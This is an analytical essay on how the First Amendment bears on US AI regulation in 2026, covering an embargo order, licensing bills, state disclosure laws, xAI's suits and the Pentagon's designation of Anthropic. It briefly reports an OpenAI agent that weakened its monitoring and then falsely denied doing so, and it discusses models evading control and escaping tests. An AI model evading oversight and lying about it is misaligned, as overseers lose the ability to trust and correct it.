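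Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds AI tools for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists claims under two statutes on international trade and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, but no First Amendment claim. One of Legion's statutory arguments was close to a First Amendment claim. Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials", a limit meant to protect free access to information, and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. But Lutnick had relied on a different statute, which has no such limit.

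No judge ruled on these questions, because Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Courts can sometimes rule on a restriction that has ended, if it is likely to recur and always ends before they can decide the case, but someone has to continue the lawsuit.

A future challenger would also face limits on judicial review. A Lawfare article on chip exports explains that Congress has exempted export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although courts can still consider whether the department had legal authority to act. A constitutional claim should also survive, because the Supreme Court requires very clear language before it reads a statute as barring one (*Webster v. Doe*, 1988). A developer that cannot use the Act to contest the evidence against its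 model therefore has more reason to rely on the First Amendment than Legion did.

### A request instead of an order

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, releasing the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the general public on 9 July.

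A White House official denied that this was a licence, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars compulsory federal licensing of AI models. Under that order, companies may volunteer to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode formalised a practice of government approval. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and, DW reports, said such a process should not become the long-term default.

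The Supreme Court has treated government requests as a prior restraint even when compliance was nominally voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors that certain titles were unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The Court held that this was a system of prior restraint without safeguards, even though the commission could not ban a book itself.

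OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best products two weeks earlier, which may have made a polite request hard to refuse. That isn't enough to prove coercion, because officials are allowed to try to persuade companies. OpenAI would have to show that it reasonably understood the request as a threat, and it has little reason to sue over a 13-day delay. Informal requests may therefore restrict releases for years without any court examining them. A published licensing law would at least let developers and the public see the rules.

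### How the bills in Congress compare

Senators on both sides of the debate over AI's benefits and dangers have an interest in clearer rules. In August, a group of them told the administration that evaluating frontier models ultimately requires a statute (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Bills that do not pass by early January will lapse. They could be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

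Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a drug licence, since it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator may refuse approval because of the content of the model's output, *Freedman* suggests that the regulator should have to prove the danger and go to court quickly. If the regulator reviews only security and control, under *Thomas* the law could leave it to the developer to sue. Either way, the law needs a deadline. Testing a model takes longer than watching a film, so a judge might accept more than the 57 days that were too long for film review in Chicago, but not an open-ended review. Congress could provide that a model counts as approved if the regulator misses the deadline.

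The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff (2026) had also called for independent monitors there in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Like a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, an evaluator who only watches and reports restrains nobody's speech. The draft would also let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast their capabilities grow. The power to block would need safeguards like those required for a licensing scheme. A limit on growth would be easier to defend if it were based on computing power rather than on an official's judgment of how much the model's knowledge had grown.

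Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Representative Trahan's office (2026) says violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, a developer could demand an expedited hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. *Freedman* also puts the burden on the government, but it requires a prompt ruling from a judge, and here the department that issued the order would hold the first hearing.

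Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. It later circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

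| Rule or proposal | Who must prove the case | When a judge rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Freedman* (content-based licence) | The government, in court | Promptly, after at most a brief hold |
| *Thomas* (content-neutral permit) | The applicant may have to sue | After a refusal, through the ordinary courts |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic, by applying for a licence | No judge ruled before the withdrawal |
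| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, at a hearing in the department | After the order, if the developer seeks review |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, in court | Before any suspension, with no reported deadline |

Anthropic's draft protects both speech and developers more than the other proposals do, as one might expect from a developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The word "imminent" could exclude some of the worst cases. A model that would let a terrorist group build a weapon over the next year threatens many more than 50 people, but a judge may not consider the attack imminent. The draft would therefore bring back much of the problem with the incitement test.

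Its other weakness is delay. An outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to prepare a case. That may be acceptable for a model on a company's own servers, because a judge can still order the company to switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, people around the world could download them before a judge considers the case.

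*Freedman* allows a short hold while a court decides. Congress could therefore require developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing the weights of a frontier model. The regulator would have to go to court within that time or let the release proceed, and the judge would have another 14 days to rule. The developer would lose at most six or seven weeks, and the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the agency. A judge would have little time to understand a dispute about virology or software flaws, so the regulator would need to finish most of its testing before the notice period ended.

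## Can AI developers be made to disclose risks?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring developers of frontier AI models to publish safety plans or report accidents. Such laws look like the least troublesome way to act on a fear of catastrophe because they don't take models off the market or restrict their answers. They can still raise First Amendment objections, since the amendment also protects the choice not to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire couple cover the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their number plates. The Court applied the same protection to facts in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), when it struck down a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached the charities.

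A fundraiser who must open with an unflattering percentage may lose the donor before making the case for the charity. A duty to explain a decision can also help officials press for a different one. A social media company that must report twice a year on how it handles racist posts knows the attorney general will read those reports.

### Three tests for a compelled disclosure

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when the government compels speech, but businesses get less protection when they are selling something. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in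 withholding facts about his own services. Lawyers call the lenient test for "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures the *Zauderer* rule. Other regulations of commercial speech face a form of intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980).

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) separates two disputes that decide most of these cases. Judges disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond advertisements and similar offers to sell. They also disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception or any factual disclosure about a product. Many courts have taken the broader view of *Zauderer*. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), for example, the Second Circuit let Vermont require labels on lamps containing mercury, although nobody had been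 deceiving customers about the mercury and the state's aim was to keep it out of the environment.

### How the lenient rule became narrower

California once required licensed pregnancy clinics, including those opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services such as abortion. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

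The notice was entirely true, so a statement can evidently be factual and still controversial. *Climate Change Disclosures After NIFLA* describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the lenient rule now excludes only political controversies, scientific disagreements as well, or any subject on which people disagree.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has moved between these readings. In 2019 it let Berkeley require a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court faced a scientific dispute. California wanted cancer warnings on the weedkiller glyphosate, which an international agency had called a probable carcinogen and American regulators had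 not. According to Midpage's *NAWG v. Rob Bonta*, the state offered several wordings. The last included a statement that other authorities disagreed, but the court still found it neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, applied intermediate scrutiny and blocked the warning.

Courts went further in two 2024 decisions, holding that certain corporate reports were not commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Although a platform could answer that it had no definition, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law sought companies' opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that a state could still make a platform publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

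*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a separate case from the 2025 decision of the same name, concerned a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and objected that the state was enlisting companies as its censors. The assessments were confidential documents for the attorney general, so keeping reports from the public does not guarantee lenient review. But the judges objected because the risk to be assessed was children's exposure to speech the state disliked, and they said that a duty to assess other kinds of risk might cause no problem.

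The most useful precedent for AI safety laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a greenhouse gas case that the Ninth Circuit decided by two votes to one on 9 November 2026. California had passed one law requiring large companies to report their emissions and another requiring them to report their financial risks from climate change. The court allowed the state to require emissions figures for a company's own operations and the energy it buys. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court compared these figures to product warnings for investors and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* would apply. The court credited studies in which similar reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

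Figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions did not qualify as commercial speech, because they concerned other people's conduct. The reports on climate risk did not qualify either. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and harm to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly, so both requirements probably failed strict scrutiny.

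The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, and other judges may not follow it. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions figures as well, reasoning that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, a state could not defend a requirement that developers publish AI safety data just by showing that investors want it.

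### xAI's challenge to a training-data law

A lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013, a law unrelated to catastrophic risk, may decide which First Amendment test applies to AI safety disclosures. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. It does not have to reveal the model's weights or the data itself.

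Musk's AI company, then called xAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech and tries to influence the opinions in its models' output by targeting their training data. It also called the law too vague and said the state was taking its property through a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

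On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's challenge continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He classed the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on its medical answers. xAI had quoted a complaint about biased data as evidence of the state's real aim, but the complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute regulates a model's output.

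Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. He still used the *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every customer, but he thought later evidence might show that they were of limited use or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end but had not shown that it was likely to win, as a preliminary injunction requires.

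xAI's trade-secret claim fared badly because the company described the AI industry in general terms and did not show what was special about its own data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

On appeal, xAI argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity" and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might prove later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). The objection has some force because the government has the burden of proof under intermediate scrutiny, and the Supreme Court said in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burden at the preliminary stage is the same as at trial. A gap in the evidence should therefore count against California, unless the summaries are so obviously useful that the state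 needs little proof.

California wants the appeals court to apply a more lenient test, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports it. The institute argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* that courts should relax their review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. FIRE is more hostile to such laws. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* warns that compelled disclosures and interference with AI design raise serious First Amendment problems.

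If the appeals court applied strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, the state laws on frontier models would be in danger too. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, compared the lawsuit to an existential risk because it probably won't succeed but would do enormous damage if it did (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

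xAI has made a different kind of claim in Colorado, where a state law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as lending and hiring. Relying on *Moody*, it says Colorado may not make it reshape the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on contested subjects. That is an objection to controlling outputs, so winning it would not by itself release xAI from a duty to publish facts. The company sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the law before its planned start on 30 June, and the case was still at the complaint stage when Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, described it in mid-April.

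### What the laws on frontier models require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in Sanders's bill. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments along with basic facts about the model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

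New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 has similar disclosure duties from the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

The duties differ enough that a court could uphold some and strike down others.

| Duty | Example | Likely test | Main weakness |
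|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing facts | A model's release date and intended uses | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | The state may have to show that the facts are useful |
| Publishing judgments | A summary of the catastrophic risks a model poses | Intermediate scrutiny if the court treats it as product information; strict scrutiny if it follows the climate-risk ruling | The company must give an opinion about an uncertain future |
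| Reporting to officials only | An incident report | Usually a lenient test | Strict scrutiny is possible if officials want opinions about harmful speech |
| Independent audits | Illinois's annual audit | A lenient test for access to records; possibly a stricter one for publishing the auditor's opinion | The company may have to publish criticism it disputes |

#### Facts and incident reports

Like the emissions figures in *Sanchez*, an incident report describes something that has already happened in the company's own operations. Governments have long required such reports after plane crashes and industrial accidents. A state can also easily explain why it needs to know that a model has escaped a test environment, whereas California has had to argue about why customers need to know a dataset's size.

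Some incidents are harder to classify. SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then falsely denied doing so might meet that description. OpenAI could report what the agent did without giving an opinion, but it would have to form an opinion about the risk to decide whether the law required a report. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a model disables monitoring, though it would then receive many trivial reports.

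The state's case is also stronger when the report goes only to officials. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to a confidential filing, partly because only the regulator would see it. The *NetChoice* assessments were also confidential, but they were about which speech might harm children. A developer that reports the theft of its weights to the Office of Emergency Services is not giving an opinion about speech.

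#### Published risk assessments

Suppose a developer runs the kind of trial described earlier, comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet. The developer discloses facts if it publishes how many succeed in each group, but saying that the model "does not materially increase the risk of a biological attack" is a judgment, and a competitor could draw the opposite conclusion from the same trial.

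Companies would cite the climate-risk part of *Sanchez* against any duty to publish such a judgment. A prediction about what terrorists may do with a model is at least as uncertain as one about future climate legislation, and it concerns the conduct of people outside the company, as the figures for suppliers' emissions did. California could reply that the assessment concerns a product the company makes, and that product warnings have always depended on predictions about how customers will behave. For example, a ladder manufacturer warns people not to stand on the top step because it expects some of them to do so.

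California's reply is fairly persuasive for tests of what a model can do, but less so for broad statements about whether society is safe. The passage in *NetChoice* about other kinds of risk could also lead a court to treat the two routes to catastrophe differently. Assessing whether an agent might evade its developer's control has little to do with speech, but assessing whether a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon is partly about the content of its answers. A company could therefore compare the chatbot assessment to the assessments of harmful content that California unsuccessfully defended in court. Even then, California would be asking about help with mass killing, which is far less politically disputed than misinformation.

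The safety frameworks are closer to the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could make companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks before SB 53 required them. But SB 53 also makes a company write a framework if it has none, and address subjects the state has chosen. A developer that thought catastrophic risk was science fiction would have to explain how it measures that risk. It could state its doubts in the same document, so the burden is lighter than having to publish a warning written by the government. But the platforms in *X Corp.* also wrote their own answers, and they still won.

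Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would want evidence that publication reduces the danger. The studies of emissions reporting provided that evidence in *Sanchez*, but nobody has comparable figures for AI accidents. California could more easily show that the reports inform customers and investors, or that published promises let outsiders notice when a company breaks them.

Strict scrutiny might have the odd effect of forcing a legislature to regulate a danger when it only wanted to learn about it first. The judges in *Sanchez* thought California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies discuss climate risk. Similarly, an AI company could argue that California should require isolated test computers or secure storage for model weights, because those rules would restrict less speech, even though they would cost the company far more than writing a report.

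SB 53 also restricts what developers say voluntarily, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Applied to a sales brochure, this is an ordinary rule against deception. Prosecuting a chief executive for writing in a newspaper that the danger is negligible would be more troubling, because that statement is also a political opinion. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect most opinions of this kind.

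#### Independent audits

An auditor's inspection of a developer's records and test results is conduct and does not force the developer to speak. Publishing the auditor's conclusions raises a harder issue. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer might argue that being required to publish a critical audit on its own website is much the same.

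A developer has a weaker First Amendment objection when the auditor checks a defined fact, such as whether the company ran the tests its framework promised. Public companies have had to publish audited accounts for decades, and those accounts include many estimates. A finding that a model is "unacceptably dangerous" would involve more judgment and give the developer a stronger objection. The state could reduce the problem by collecting the audit and publishing it on a government website, since the government does not compel a company to speak when the government publishes its own information.

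### Is a "catastrophic" risk too controversial to disclose?

If any serious disagreement made a subject controversial, almost no disclosure about AI catastrophe would qualify for the *Zauderer* rule. Hundreds of experts have signed a statement about extinction, while Barthold and others see another technology panic. The glyphosate decision shows that a court may apply a stricter test when the disagreement is scientific rather than political. On that reading, an official warning that "this model may contribute to human extinction" would fail under *Zauderer*, even if the state carefully mentioned the other side.

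SB 53 requires no such warning. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. A company can assess such a risk without taking a position on extinction. Calling 51 deaths catastrophic may be a political choice, but using a different label, such as "class A risk", would not change the threshold.

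A label matters more when a company has to apply it to itself. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges had earlier objected that this phrase made a company confess blood on its hands. Requiring a developer to call its model a "catastrophic-risk system" would invite the same objection, even if the developer did not dispute the test results behind the label.

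The judges in *Sanchez* let the emissions disclosure requirement stand partly because no company had to "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions" or endorse California's climate policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. A state could therefore require a developer to publish how often its model helped testers complete a dangerous laboratory task, and leave readers to decide whether the number is alarming. Readers would lose some useful information without the developer's interpretation, because its experts usually understand the number better than they do.

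## How do courts tell a real danger from a pretext for punishing a company?

An official who fears an AI company's product and an official who wants to punish the company for criticising him may sign the same order, and both will say that the product threatens national security. Courts often defer to that claim, as the Supreme Court did in *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok*, so the official who wants to punish the company has good reason to make it. The claim is especially easy to make about AI because an official can truthfully call any frontier model unpredictable.

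In 2026 two federal courts examined the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". They considered much the same events, but one court saw retaliation and the other saw a contract dispute. The Pentagon said it feared that the company's safety limits would make a military system fail, which is a much smaller harm than human extinction. But a government could also cite catastrophic risk as a pretext for punishing a developer, and a court would have to look for the same signs of a hidden motive.

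### What a company has to prove

A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government seriously harmed it, and that the speech was the cause. Causation is usually the hardest to prove because officials tend to have several reasons for acting. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, but had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court ruled that once the teacher showed that his speech had played a substantial part in the decision, the board had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

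A real danger does not rule out pretext. A regulator may have good grounds to suspend a model but do so only because the developer's chief executive criticized him in a newspaper.

Government contractors have this protection too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied it to a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county officials who hired him. The Court allowed the government more leeway than it would have over an ordinary citizen, because a government that hires a contractor has a legitimate interest in getting the work done.

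Officials can also punish a speaker through third parties. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that after the 2018 Parkland school shooting, the New York regulator Maria Vullo told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices let the suit proceed. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. A court asks whether the recipient could reasonably have understood the message as a threat. Some of the insurance policies the association endorsed were illegal, and Vullo could enforce the law against them, but not use that power to punish the association's advocacy. Officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI developer through the investors and cloud providers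 it depends on.

### A dispute over two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. Both sides also argued their case in public.

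On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

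Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* says this is why the dispute ended up in two courts. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section, along with the two announcements, in a California trial court. Section 4713 of the procurement code concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to designations under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

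Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her on 26 March. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but did not rule on the merits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

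### How the two courts ruled

Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, this time with a final judgment. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing and had misused section 3252. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The president's ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
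| Danger the statute requires | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product, with or without a bad motive |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None over a model already delivered | Enough, because it trains the model |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| First Amendment claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Lin wanted some basis for believing that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, who warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation but did not explain how. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. It also could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and the Pentagon tested every new version before using it. By the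 summer the government had backed away from the claim of secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted less evidence, partly because section 4713 requires less. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the designation. Claude had refused some government requests, a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas, and Anthropic admits that it builds limits into the model. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)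 says the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates.

Some of that evidence seems weak given Lin's account. The refusals she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

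The worry about training is more serious. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so it could train a future version to refuse other tasks, and a test might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not access a model after delivery does not rule this out. But every AI supplier has the same power over its next model, so the worry does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

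The two courts disagreed less about the First Amendment than their results suggest. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he rejected the claim because he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not reach the First Amendment question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude's answers are speech. The protected speech was Amodei's and the company's, so a developer could win a case like this even if Salib is right about AI outputs.

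On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

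### Reading the officials' motives

Both courts relied on timing. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had hired it and kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. Lin noted that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute, although Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years. The punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement.

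That statement was both a refusal and a criticism, so what happened the next day fits either explanation. Hegseth's ultimatum is more revealing, and it helps the Pentagon because he had tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's statement. But the government later told Lin that it worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. If that was the real danger, signing would not have removed it, and it is hard to see why Hegseth offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by signing.

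The judges also disagreed about how much weight to give officials' words. Hegseth's post of 27 February attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas thought that courts should rarely judge an official act by such language, and noted that the same post demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims.

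Michael's memo is better evidence than a social media post, because he wrote it to justify the designation. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon could reply that any customer trusts a supplier less after the supplier discusses their negotiations in public. That might be a reason to find another supplier, but a newspaper interview is very weak evidence that a company will sabotage its software.

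Departures from normal procedure can also suggest that officials decided first and looked for reasons later. Hegseth called his decision "final" four days before he signed the formal findings. Section 3252 required him to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded procedural errors. According to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit majority treated the errors under section 4713 as harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is awkward in a retaliation case, because a hearing would not change the mind of an official determined to punish a critic either.

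A remedy that doesn't fit the threat is another sign of pretext. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, or told the company on 4 March that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos. The ban on contractors also covered business unrelated to the military, and it worked much like the pressure on Lloyd's in *Vullo*. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. Lin concluded that the government had gone beyond its powers as a customer, so the extra leeway from *Umbehr* did not apply.

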